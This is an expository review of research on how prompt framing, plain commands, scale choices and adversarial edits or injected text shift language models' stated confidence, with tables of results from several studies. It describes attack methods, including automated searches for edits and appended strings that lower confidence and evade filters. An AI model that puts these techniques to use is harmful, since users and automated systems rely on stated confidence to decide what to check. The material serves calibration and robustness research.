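# Steering a language model's stated confidence through prompt framing and injected instructions

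## How a model's confidence is read and what counts as steering it

A large language model is a program that continues text. If a user asks one for the capital of Australia and how sure it is, it may reply "Canberra, 95%". The model generates both the answer and the percentage as text, and the percentage depends on the words that come before it. A compliment, an expert's supposed opinion, an order to sound certain or a sentence hidden in a web page can therefore change the percentage. Readers use such percentages to decide whether to look up a claim, and automated systems use them to decide whether to pass a question to a human.

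Researchers use "verbalized confidence" or "stated confidence" to mean the number or phrase in a model's reply that expresses confidence in its answer. Steering means changing that number or phrase with text that gives no evidence about whether the answer is right. Showing that a prompt has done this takes care, because the prompt may also have changed the answer itself or a second measure of confidence, computed from the model's own probabilities.

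### Tokens, prompts and the two readings

Models process text as tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, digits, or punctuation marks. At each step, the model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

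The prompt is all the text the model receives before it replies. In a chat application, it usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (the company or developer that runs the application). The user's message follows, perhaps with earlier turns of the conversation, worked examples and documents fetched by a search tool. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) treats the user's query, the system prompt and the worked example as separate places where an attacker could plant text. Even when the user sends only a plain question, the model usually receives other text with it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) notes that the chat template supplied with the Qwen2.5 models adds a default system prompt describing the model as "a helpful assistant".

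The confidence question is the part of the prompt that asks the model to report its confidence and sets the scale and format. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, then divided the score by ten. They gave base models, which are trained only to predict text, two worked examples to continue from, and gave instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, the required format in the system prompt. Any difference between the two types in such a study therefore partly reflects the difference in their prompts.

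The second reading uses the probabilities of the answer's own tokens instead of the stated number. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each score and divides each result by their total. Since e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the token-probability confidence in A, or token confidence for short, is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. Zhang and colleagues compute it over the option tokens alone, which leaves out any probability the model gives to other tokens. A model that puts 0.44 on A, 0.06 on B and the other half on unrelated tokens therefore also has a token confidence of 0.88 in A.

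Longer answers need a rule for combining tokens. Write p₁ for the probability of the answer's first token given the prompt, p₂ for that of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on up to the last token, number T. The probability of the whole answer is the product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. The result also depends on which tokens researchers count as the answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

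Neither token probabilities nor the stated number has a good claim to be the model's true confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) argued in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim, because the paraphrases of a claim may each have a low probability if there are many of them. Token probabilities can also be high when the claim is false. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which every word follows naturally from the last. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat token confidence as an internal signal to compare with the stated number, not as the model's real uncertainty.

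Many commercial services do not release token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. Researchers studying closed models instead use sampling, in which they ask the same question several times and count how often the model gives the same answer.

Two other measures resemble token confidence but are distinct from it. One is the probability of the token "True" when a true-or-false question is added after the answer. The other uses the probabilities of the digits in the stated number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version that takes the ten possible first digits after "0." and averages the midpoints of their ranges, weighted by probability. If 9 has probability 0.6 and 7 has 0.4, the result is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. This is a finer-grained version of stated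 confidence because it uses the tokens of the number, not those of the answer.

### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A model that states 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

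The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the n answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

AUROC measures how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

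Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 for each of ten answers, and six are right. All ten fall into one bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.6, so ECE is 0.30. AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one. If adding a flattering sentence to the prompt leads the model to give the same ten answers at 0.95, ECE rises to 0.35. AUROC stays at 0.5 because the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

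AUROC and ECE diverge more sharply if the six right answers get 0.9 and the four wrong ones get 0.8. AUROC is then 1, but ECE is 0.38, worse than when all ten numbers were equal, because 0.8 is far too high for answers that are all wrong. Adding 0.05 to every number leaves AUROC at 1 and lowers ECE slightly, to 0.37. Shifting every stated confidence by the same amount therefore does not change AUROC, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress, and it can move ECE in either direction. The exception is a shift that puts every answer at 100%, which creates ties and lowers AUROC to 0.5.

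Some studies instead use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, and the score reflects both calibration and separation. For the ten answers given equal confidence, it rises from 0.33 to 0.36 when that confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

None of these measures detects steering by itself. A cue that raises an underconfident model's stated confidence can improve the model's calibration and still count as steering, because the text gave no reason for the increase. The basic quantity for detecting steering is the change in stated confidence.

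### Kinds of pressure

The most direct way to steer a model's stated confidence is to instruct it to report, say, at least 90% whatever the question. The prompt's format can steer it less visibly, for example through a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, or a worked example that happens to contain the score 5. Neither provides evidence about whether the next answer is right, so any change in stated confidence that either causes is steering, even if unintended.

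Praise and authority act through tone or status. Zhang and colleagues opened some prompts by calling the model a genius and others by calling its earlier responses totally wrong. They also tried irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. These remarks serve as a control, because if they change the model's stated confidence as much as a compliment does, the change can't be attributed to the praise.

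Persuasion usually takes several turns, in which a user disputes an answer or argues for another. It is a borderline case of steering because an argument may contain real evidence, and a change in confidence that the evidence justifies is not steering. An injected instruction is a command that someone other than the user or operator has placed in material the model reads, such as a retrieved document. It may have exactly the same wording as an ordinary command, but it differs in who wrote it and whether the model should obey it.

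Steering can lower stated confidence as well as raise it. Obadinma and Zhu designed their attacks to lower it by swapping synonyms, adding typing errors or appending strings of trigger words.

### Keeping the answer fixed

Changing the prompt can change a model's answer. If a model states 60% for "Sydney" and then 90% for "Canberra", the two numbers are about different claims, so the increase does not mean the model has become more confident in either. A fixed-answer comparison avoids this problem by comparing confidence before and after the change of prompt only on the same answer to the same question. Kim and Kang extend the rule to other measurements, requiring that the stated number, the token score and the label that marks the answer right or wrong all refer to the same answer. They note that studies that change the prompt usually change the answer too.

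A researcher who discards the answers that a cue changed needs to drop those questions from both runs. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a mean stated confidence of 0.70, and adding a cue to the prompt changes 20 of the answers. Those 20 had a mean confidence of 0.50 before the cue. The other 80 had a mean of 0.75 before and 0.80 after. If the researcher drops the changed answers from the second run only, they will compare 0.80 with the original 0.70 and report a shift of 0.10. Comparing the same 80 questions in both runs gives the correct shift, 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. The other 0.05 came from removing questions on which the model was less confident on average to begin with.

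Averaging over all 100 questions in both runs avoids that mistake but introduces another, because it includes questions where the two confidence figures describe different answers. If the 20 replacement answers have a mean confidence of 0.60, the overall mean after the cue is 0.76 and the shift is 0.06, a third of which comes from those questions. Obadinma and Zhu report average confidence before and after an attack and, separately, the percentage of answers that changed. Both measures are useful, but they do not show how far confidence moved on the answers that did not change.

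The matched shift covers only the 80 questions whose answers stayed the same. Those answers started out more confident than the rest, so their confidence had less room to rise. The shift also excludes the 20 questions on which the cue had its largest effect. Under sampling, some answers would have flipped even without the cue, and running the unchanged prompt a second time shows how many.

Some studies fix the answer before measuring the model's confidence in it. Lin and colleagues held the model's original answers constant and studied only the confidence that followed them. Xiong and colleagues tried a method they call self-probing, which collects an answer in one chat session and asks in a separate session how likely it is to be correct. A model may state a different confidence in the same answer when it appears to come from somebody else. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in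 an answer presented as their own output than in one the user provides, according to earlier work that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarize. When Kim and Kang put the answer back in the model's own turn without naming an author, the model's average stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any setting.

### When the cue arrives

Each token's probability depends only on the text before it, so a cue placed before the answer can change both the answer's token probability and the model's stated confidence. If the cue comes after the answer, it cannot change a token probability already recorded, but it can still change the stated confidence if the model has yet to give it or is asked again.

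Confidence divergence is the change in stated confidence minus the change in token confidence for the same answer. If a compliment precedes the question, and stated confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while token confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.91, the divergence is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. If the compliment comes after the answer, token confidence has already been recorded and stays at 0.88, so the divergence is the full 0.10. Some of the divergence in an experiment that places the cue after the answer therefore results from the design, and does not prove that the stated number no longer tracks the model's probabilities.

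A researcher can get around this by running the answer through the model again with the cue in front of it and recomputing its token probabilities. This is a legitimate but slightly different measurement, of how probable the answer would be if the model had to write it after the cue. The result also depends heavily on the surrounding prompt. In Kim and Kang's experiments, identical answers had a mean token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them.

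When a cue comes before the answer, both confidence readings can change, but so can the answer, which means the researcher must match items. Placing the cue after the answer keeps the answer fixed, but the recorded token confidence no longer serves as a comparison. Zhang and colleagues placed their praise and criticism before the question and collected the answer and score in one reply. They left it to future work to get an answer first and then ask about confidence.

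When a single prompt asks for both an answer and the model's confidence in it, the confidence question comes before the answer and could in principle affect the answer's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the question did not change accuracy and had small effects on the token probabilities. In the instruction-tuned models, no measure they tested changed significantly.

### Early work and what has changed since

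Lin and colleagues introduced the term "verbalized probability" in 2022. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example paired one of the model's own answers with a confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of problem. When they tested the model on other arithmetic questions that had several correct answers, its stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0%, against 37.4% for confidence read from token probabilities. On multiplication and division, stated confidence had the larger error, 15.5% against 10.4%. Putting fifty examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, brought calibration close to that of the fine-tuned model, an early sign of how much the prompt can affect stated confidence.

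A year later, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence without first training them to do so. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat, all trained with human feedback, on three sets of factual questions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's conditional probability, which they estimated from ten sampled answers because most of the services did not supply token probabilities. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the estimated probability. This is not quite a comparison with token confidence, though the result is often cited as evidence that stated confidence is better.

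Tian and colleagues also varied when they asked for the probability, either in the same reply as the answer or in a second turn. With a single guess from ChatGPT, asking in a second turn gave worse calibration on all three datasets, for instance 0.131 against 0.068 on trivia. The timing of the question therefore changes the stated confidence even when the prompt contains no cue.

Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing five models of the same period on arithmetic, commonsense, law and ethics questions. Stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, well above accuracy. GPT-4 did best, with an average AUROC of only 62.7%. When asked to reason step by step about school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was a low 0.064, but identical confidence scores can't distinguish errors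 from correct answers. The clustering also matters for steering experiments, because stated confidence that starts at 95% can hardly rise, so a study that tries to raise it may find little effect.

Not all newer models are overconfident, so generalizations from 2023 need to be checked model by model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 closed models from the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 families on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale and was underconfident on all four types of question. It and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

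*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a training method that rewards justified confidence and penalizes confident errors, applied only after the model has finished its reasoning. Training a model this way does not necessarily make its stated confidence resistant to pressure. The *ConfidenceBench* test used a single confidence question with no cues, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede that its numbers may partly reflect prompt framing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so anyone who wants to steer these models experimentally has to measure the unsteered baseline first.

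## Experiments that tell the model how confident to be

The most direct way to steer a model's stated confidence is to name the level wanted. Obadinma and Zhu tried this in a side experiment to their study of attacks, using Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5, a closed model that OpenAI has since replaced. They appended one of 12 short phrases to each question. Five named a level, from "I'm 0% Confident" to "I'm 100% Confident". Four asked for a low, high, moderate or random score, and three told the model to be overconfident, to be underconfident or to have uncertain confidence.

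### Naming a level

The researchers asked for confidence in four ways. The direct way requested only an answer letter and a percentage. The step-by-step way had the model reason first. The per-step way had it attach a confidence to each step, and the researchers combined these into a geometric mean. The averaged way took the mean of three sampled step-by-step replies. These are the mean confidence figures, in percent, for the direct way:

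| Phrase | Llama-3-8B, in user's question | Llama-3-8B, in system prompt | GPT-3.5, in user's question | GPT-3.5, in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 86.8 | about 94.5 | about 94.5 |
| "I'm 0% Confident" | 22.1 | 73.1 | 69.4 | 94.9 |
| "I'm 25% Confident" | 32.8 | 62.2 | 32.3 | 91.8 |
| "I'm 50% Confident" | 52.3 | 72.5 | 52.8 | 91.1 |
| "I'm 75% Confident" | 75.3 | 82.5 | 75.2 | 90.2 |
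| "I'm 100% Confident" | 98.4 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Request for a low score | 25.6 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 65.6 |
| Request for a high score | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 95.0 |

When the phrase followed the user's question, both models mostly gave numbers close to the one in the phrase. The exception was GPT-3.5, which gave 69.4% after "I'm 0% Confident". That wording is ambiguous, since the user may be describing their own doubt. The ambiguity seems to matter more when the model reasons first. With step-by-step replies, the 0% phrase left Llama-3-8B's mean unchanged at 88.7%, and GPT-3.5's rose by 1.4 points. An explicit request for a low score still lowered the two models' means to 41.4% and 43.5%.

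Increases were smaller because there was little room for them. A request for a high score raised GPT-3.5's mean confidence under the direct method by 0.7 points and changed only 16% of its scores. The per-step method started much lower, at about 69%, and "I'm 100% Confident" raised that mean by 28 points.

Across all phrases and ways of asking, 91.7% of Llama-3-8B's confidence numbers and 87.4% of GPT-3.5's changed. Where the mean fell, the average drop was 21.0 points for Llama-3-8B and 26.8 for GPT-3.5, and where it rose, the average rise was 6.7 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.5 for GPT-3.5. The share of numbers that changed is a poor guide to the size of the effect because it counts moves in both directions. For example, the 0% phrase changed 54% of Llama-3-8B's step-by-step numbers but left their mean the same.

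Some answers changed too, and Obadinma and Zhu do not report confidence separately for the answers that stayed the same. Their figures do set a lower limit on that shift, though. Write D for the mean drop in points and f for the share of answers that changed. Confidence on a changed answer can have fallen by 100 points at most, so the mean drop on the unchanged answers must be at least

$$\frac{D - 100f}{1 - f}$$

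When GPT-3.5 was asked directly, adding "I'm 25% Confident" lowered its mean stated confidence by 62.2 points. The phrase changed 3.3% of the answers that had been right and 23.4% of those that had been wrong, so at most 23.4% of all answers changed, and stated confidence in the unchanged answers fell by at least 50 points. The same calculation for Llama-3-8B, with the request for a low score, gives a drop of at least 36 points. However, the researchers scored any reply without a readable confidence as a random guess, which is 25% on a four-option question. They describe such replies as rare. Unless they were common under these phrases, a plain command did change stated confidence without changing the answer.

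Averaged over the four ways of asking, the phrases changed 72.1% of Llama-3-8B's right answers, compared with 9.3% of GPT-3.5's. The Llama figure calls for caution because the software that extracted the answers probably misread many replies. Llama's step-by-step rates are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that only 11 of its 200 answers were counted as right, far fewer than guessing would produce.

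Moving the phrase to the system prompt weakened its effect, especially for GPT-3.5. "I'm 25% Confident" lowered that model's direct mean by 62.2 points when placed in the user's question, but by only 2.7 points when placed in the system prompt, where it changed just 22.5% of the numbers. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that the models mostly ignored the phrase there because it was not central to the task. Position may also have mattered, since a phrase at the end of the question is closer to the start of the reply. However, a request for a low score in the system prompt still lowered every one of GPT-3.5's direct numbers, by 29 points on average.

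### Searching for edits that lower confidence

The main part of Obadinma and Zhu's study looked for prompt changes that a reader might miss, unlike an obvious command such as "provide a low confidence score". An automated search tried small edits to a prompt, such as synonyms, typing errors and swapped or deleted words, and kept those that lowered the model's stated confidence. It rejected any edit that left the text less than 80% similar to the original on an automatic measure. A second kind of search built a short string of words, or a natural-sounding sentence, to add to the system prompt. Obadinma and Zhu then tested the addition on questions that the search had not used.

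The questions came from a medical entrance exam, a test of common misconceptions and a set of true-or-false puzzles. The results below are averages over all three sets and all four ways of asking. "Affected" means that an edit lowered the model's stated confidence, or that added text changed it in either direction.

| Change to the prompt | Model | Mean drop (points) | Affected | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
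|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the question | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Words replaced, swapped or deleted in the question | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| The same | Llama-3-70B | 4.7 | 32.5% | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| The same | GPT-4o | 6.6 | 46.7% | 25.0% | 58.4% |
| Random words about confidence, added | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 57.7% | 45.2% | 62.0% |
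| Searched words, added | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 66.2% | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Searched words, added | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 41.9% | 6.9% | 26.2% |
| Searched sentence, added | GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 69.0% | 6.5% | 25.9% |

These mean drops are much smaller than those from plain commands, and the larger models fared about the same as the smaller ones. The random words, which served as a control, changed more than half of Llama-3-8B's confidence numbers and nearly half of its right answers, but lowered its mean confidence by only 0.3 points. Any odd string of words in the system prompt would therefore probably have changed most of the answers that changed in the searched version, although the 10-point drop in confidence is harder to explain that way.

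The study's introduction mentions confidence reductions of up to 30% and answer changes of up to 100%. Among the attacks that added text, the largest mean drop in confidence was 29.5 points, for Llama-3-8B with step-by-step replies on the misconceptions test. In that setting, all of the model's originally right answers changed, but the reported rates again fit a total of only 11 right answers out of 200, which is a weak basis for a general claim about confidence or accuracy.

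The averages are also poor evidence that the edits steer confidence when the answer stays the same, because the answers changed often. The edit search stopped as soon as the answer changed and recorded the confidence given at that point, so for the 74% of wrong answers that changed under word edits, the "before" and "after" numbers describe confidence in different answers. The lower limit used for the plain commands doesn't help here, because it falls below zero with drops of 5 to 10 points and this many changed answers.

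Obadinma and Zhu found that the largest shifts in confidence occurred where the answer changed. They also ran versions of the search that prioritized confidence alone, and from these concluded that the vulnerability was not strongly tied to answer changes. Confidence therefore probably shifts even when the answer stays the same, but the size of this effect is unclear.

If replies are sampled at random and a researcher tries many edits and keeps the one with the lowest reading, the recorded confidence falls even if no edit has any real effect. Word edits lowered 67% of Llama-3-8B's confidence numbers on the misconceptions test under the averaged method, which uses sampling, and 22% under the step-by-step method, which does not. Noise need not account for the whole gap, because averaging three numbers also makes small changes more likely. Running the final prompt again several times would separate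 real drops from noise.

Stated confidence hardly moved when text was altered without a search that targeted confidence. Movie reviews that other researchers had altered to cause errors cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 100% to about 86%, while its mean confidence fell by at most about 5 points. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from questions one by one, starting with the most influential, mean confidence stayed within 15 points of the original even with most of the question gone, although answers changed more and more often. Stated confidence thus responded far more to an instruction than to the loss of information needed to answer.

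Asking for confidence in a separate step, without telling the model that the answer was its own, gave little protection. Mean drops were 8.6 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.8 for GPT-3.5. The researchers also reworded the whole prompt or added random disturbances to it, to try to break up an added sentence. Both defences also changed confidence on clean prompts. Filters for suspicious text missed most of the attacked prompts.

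### Why system prompts look both more and less exposed

Edits found by search lowered confidence more in the system prompt than in the user's question, the reverse of the pattern for plain commands. Word edits lowered it by an average of 11.2 points in the system prompt and just under 5 in the user's question. Both figures cover only the direct and step-by-step ways of asking, the only two Obadinma and Zhu used to test system prompt edits.

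The two experiments changed the system prompt in different ways. In this study, the system prompt contained the confidence question, with instructions for the answer and the scale. A search could replace or delete words in those instructions, whereas a plain command left them intact and added a competing sentence. The search also had more text to work on and could tailor its edits to each question. Successful searches took an average of 58 attempts in system prompts and 9 in users' questions, while each plain command was a single fixed phrase.

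Much of the 11.2-point average also comes from one model and one way of asking. On the true-or-false puzzles, edits to the system prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's step-by-step confidence from 92.4% to 51.8%. GPT-3.5's confidence did not fall by more than about 5 points in any setting.

A request for a low score in the system prompt still lowered the direct means by 49.9 and 29.0 points, far more than the searched edits did on average, though it was weak compared with the same request in the user's message. An attacker may be unable to change either the system prompt or the user's message, which is why other researchers have put commands inside retrieved documents.

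### Prompts tuned to make the model sound sure

The experiments so far measured the confidence the model stated. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested how a demand for confidence affects 19 measures of uncertainty, including stated confidence. Others use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, compare several sampled answers, or use the model's internal activity. The researchers placed a short prompt before each question. For Llama-3-8B, they told the model to be confident, avoid hesitation and answer with conviction. For GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, they used an automated search to find a similar prompt.

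The researchers tested 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 school mathematics problems, running each experiment five times. They scored every measure by its prediction rejection ratio, which is computed by discarding answers, most uncertain first, and tracking the accuracy of the rest. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0. Like AUROC, the ratio depends only on how the answers are ranked.

The confident prompts lowered the ratio in several tests. Measures based on token probabilities suffered most on GPT-4o-mini, and measures that compare sampled answers held up better than the rest. Earlier chat history and typing errors did little harm to most measures, so the drop isn't just what any change to the prompt would cause. The drop also means that token confidence can't be assumed to be a steady standard for judging a steered number, at least when the prompt comes before the answer, as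 it did here.

Bakman and colleagues found that the measures became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they did not hold answers fixed, and their ranking score cannot show whether the prompts made the models state higher numbers. Many applications accept or reject answers at a fixed cut-off, so they need more than a good ranking. Such cut-offs were unreliable even without a confident prompt. When the researchers set one for Llama-3-8B's stated confidence on mathematics problems and applied it to trivia, the share of errors it caught missed the target by 28 percentage points on average. Any cue that shifts all the numbers would move answers across the cut-off, even if their order stayed the same.

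### Instructions meant to improve calibration

Developers may also want to steer confidence, usually downwards, because many models overstate it. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*. They wanted a model to consult documents only when it could not answer correctly without them, so they asked it to label each answer "certain" or "uncertain". To discourage false certainty, they warned the model that it would be punished for a wrong answer it had labelled certain.

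The warning affected Llama 2, a small open model, much more than GPT-4. On questions taken from Google searches, Llama 2's share of "uncertain" labels rose from 16.8% to 69.2%, while GPT-4's rose from 13.6% to 21.0% on a smaller sample of 500. Llama 2 applied the label to more of its wrong answers, up from 22% to 76%, but also to more of its right ones, up from 5% to 45%. The warning slightly reduced the share of GPT-4's labels that matched whether its answer was correct, from 67.2% to 65.4%.

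The answers also changed. On these questions, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 29.9% to 22.8% and GPT-4's from 59.2% to 53.8%, so some of the additional doubt may have been about new, worse answers. Another prompt in the study avoided this problem by challenging an answer the model had already given. Accuracy did not change, but Llama 2 labelled 97.4% of its answers uncertain, whether they were right or wrong.

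*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used numbers instead of labels and tried instructions to raise confidence as well as lower it. It puts each question to a model five times, once with a plain prompt and once with each of four instructions. The "cautious" instruction says that the decisions are important and that the model should avoid high confidence in a wrong answer. The "very cautious" one also tells the model to give low confidence on almost all answers. The two confident instructions mirror these.

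Nearly all of the steering of GPT-3.5 came from the added instruction about what kind of number to write. Talk of important decisions did very little without it. When the model answered without reasoning first, "very cautious" lowered its mean confidence by 15 to 26 points on the seven test sets, while "cautious" lowered it by less than 2 points on every set. "Confident" was meant to raise confidence but slightly lowered it on all seven sets, and "very confident" changed it by between −0.7 and +5.4 points. The model's confidence was already high, which limited the increases but cannot explain why "cautious" had so little effect.

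Zhou and colleagues did not use any of the steered numbers alone as the final confidence. They took the mean of all five, μ, and reduced it when the replies disagreed:

$$c = \mu \times \kappa_{\text{ans}} \times \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

Here κ_ans is the share of replies that gave the most common answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the five confidence numbers. If the numbers are 0.60, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, and four of the five answers agree, then the mean is 0.84, κ_ans is 0.8 and σ is about 0.124. The last factor is therefore 0.87, and the combined confidence is 0.59. The idea is that a model with good grounds for an answer will repeat it, and give much the same number, even when pushed in different directions.

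With step-by-step reasoning, the method cut GPT-3.5's average ECE from 0.298 to 0.126 and raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.751. For Llama-3-70B, ECE fell from 0.111 to 0.073 and AUROC rose from 0.581 to 0.770. GPT-4 also improved. However, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.4%, because the method also used the combined score to choose which of the five answers to return. Choosing the most common answer instead raised accuracy to 66.8%, with almost the same ECE (0.129).

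It is less certain how much of the gain comes from the steering, since asking any question five times shows how stable the answer is. On five of the test sets, Zhou and colleagues compared their method with five samples from an unchanged prompt. For GPT-3.5, repeated sampling alone raised AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730, and the steered version reached 0.754. The advantage was larger for Llama-3-70B, where steering reached 0.745 and repeated sampling 0.652. The two methods also combined their replies differently, so these gaps cannot be attributed to the instructions alone.

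ECE improves partly for a mechanical reason. Both correction factors are at most 1, so the combined confidence can never exceed the mean of the five numbers, and the "very cautious" reply lowers that mean as well. Lowering confidence suits an overconfident model but would worsen the calibration of an underconfident one, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every type of question in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. The same four instructions are still in use, for instance in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026). But all these experiments measured shifts in models released in 2024 or earlier, and the results may not carry over to models that start out less confident.

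## Experiments that change the scale, the examples or the wording of the confidence question

A prompt can change a model's stated confidence without asking for a particular level. Every confidence question sets a scale, many prompts include worked examples, and a developer can word the same request in many ways. Most studies treat these choices as neutral. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested the effect of the scale on much newer models than those in the experiments with direct instructions: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters.

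The models answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Each prompt asked for a whole number between a lower limit defined as "no confidence at all" and an upper limit defined as "absolute certainty", and only these limits changed.

### Round numbers on the usual scale

On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions and got 79% of those right. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often, for 42% of the questions, and got 85% of those right. Both Llama 4 models wrote 90 most often. Xiong and colleagues saw the same preference for multiples of five in 2023, so it has lasted through several generations of models.

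If a model's stated confidence clusters almost entirely at 90, 95 and 100, a cue cannot raise every reply by one point. An average rise of one point may instead mean that a fifth of the replies rose by five points and the rest did not change.

### Which scale separates right from wrong best

Dai and Wang judged each scale by how well the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones. They converted all replies to a range of 0 to 1 and set a cut-off for high confidence. H is the share of right answers above the cut-off and F is the share of wrong answers above it. Their measure, meta-d′, comes from research on human perception:

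$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers lie above the cut-off, meta-d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. If the two shares are equal, it is 0. Dai and Wang then divided meta-d′ by d′, a quantity meant to capture how much information about correctness is available at all. A ratio of 1 would mean that the stated numbers convey all of it. These are the ratios, averaged over the three sets of questions:

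| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 | 20–100 | 40–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
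| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Among the scales that start at zero, 0–20 did best for every model and 0–5 did worst. The older Llama-3-8B, which Dai and Wang added for this comparison only, followed the same pattern. 0–20 also did better than 0–100 when they sampled replies at random instead of using greedy decoding, and when they reversed the labels so that the lowest number meant certainty. They ran those checks on only one or two models.

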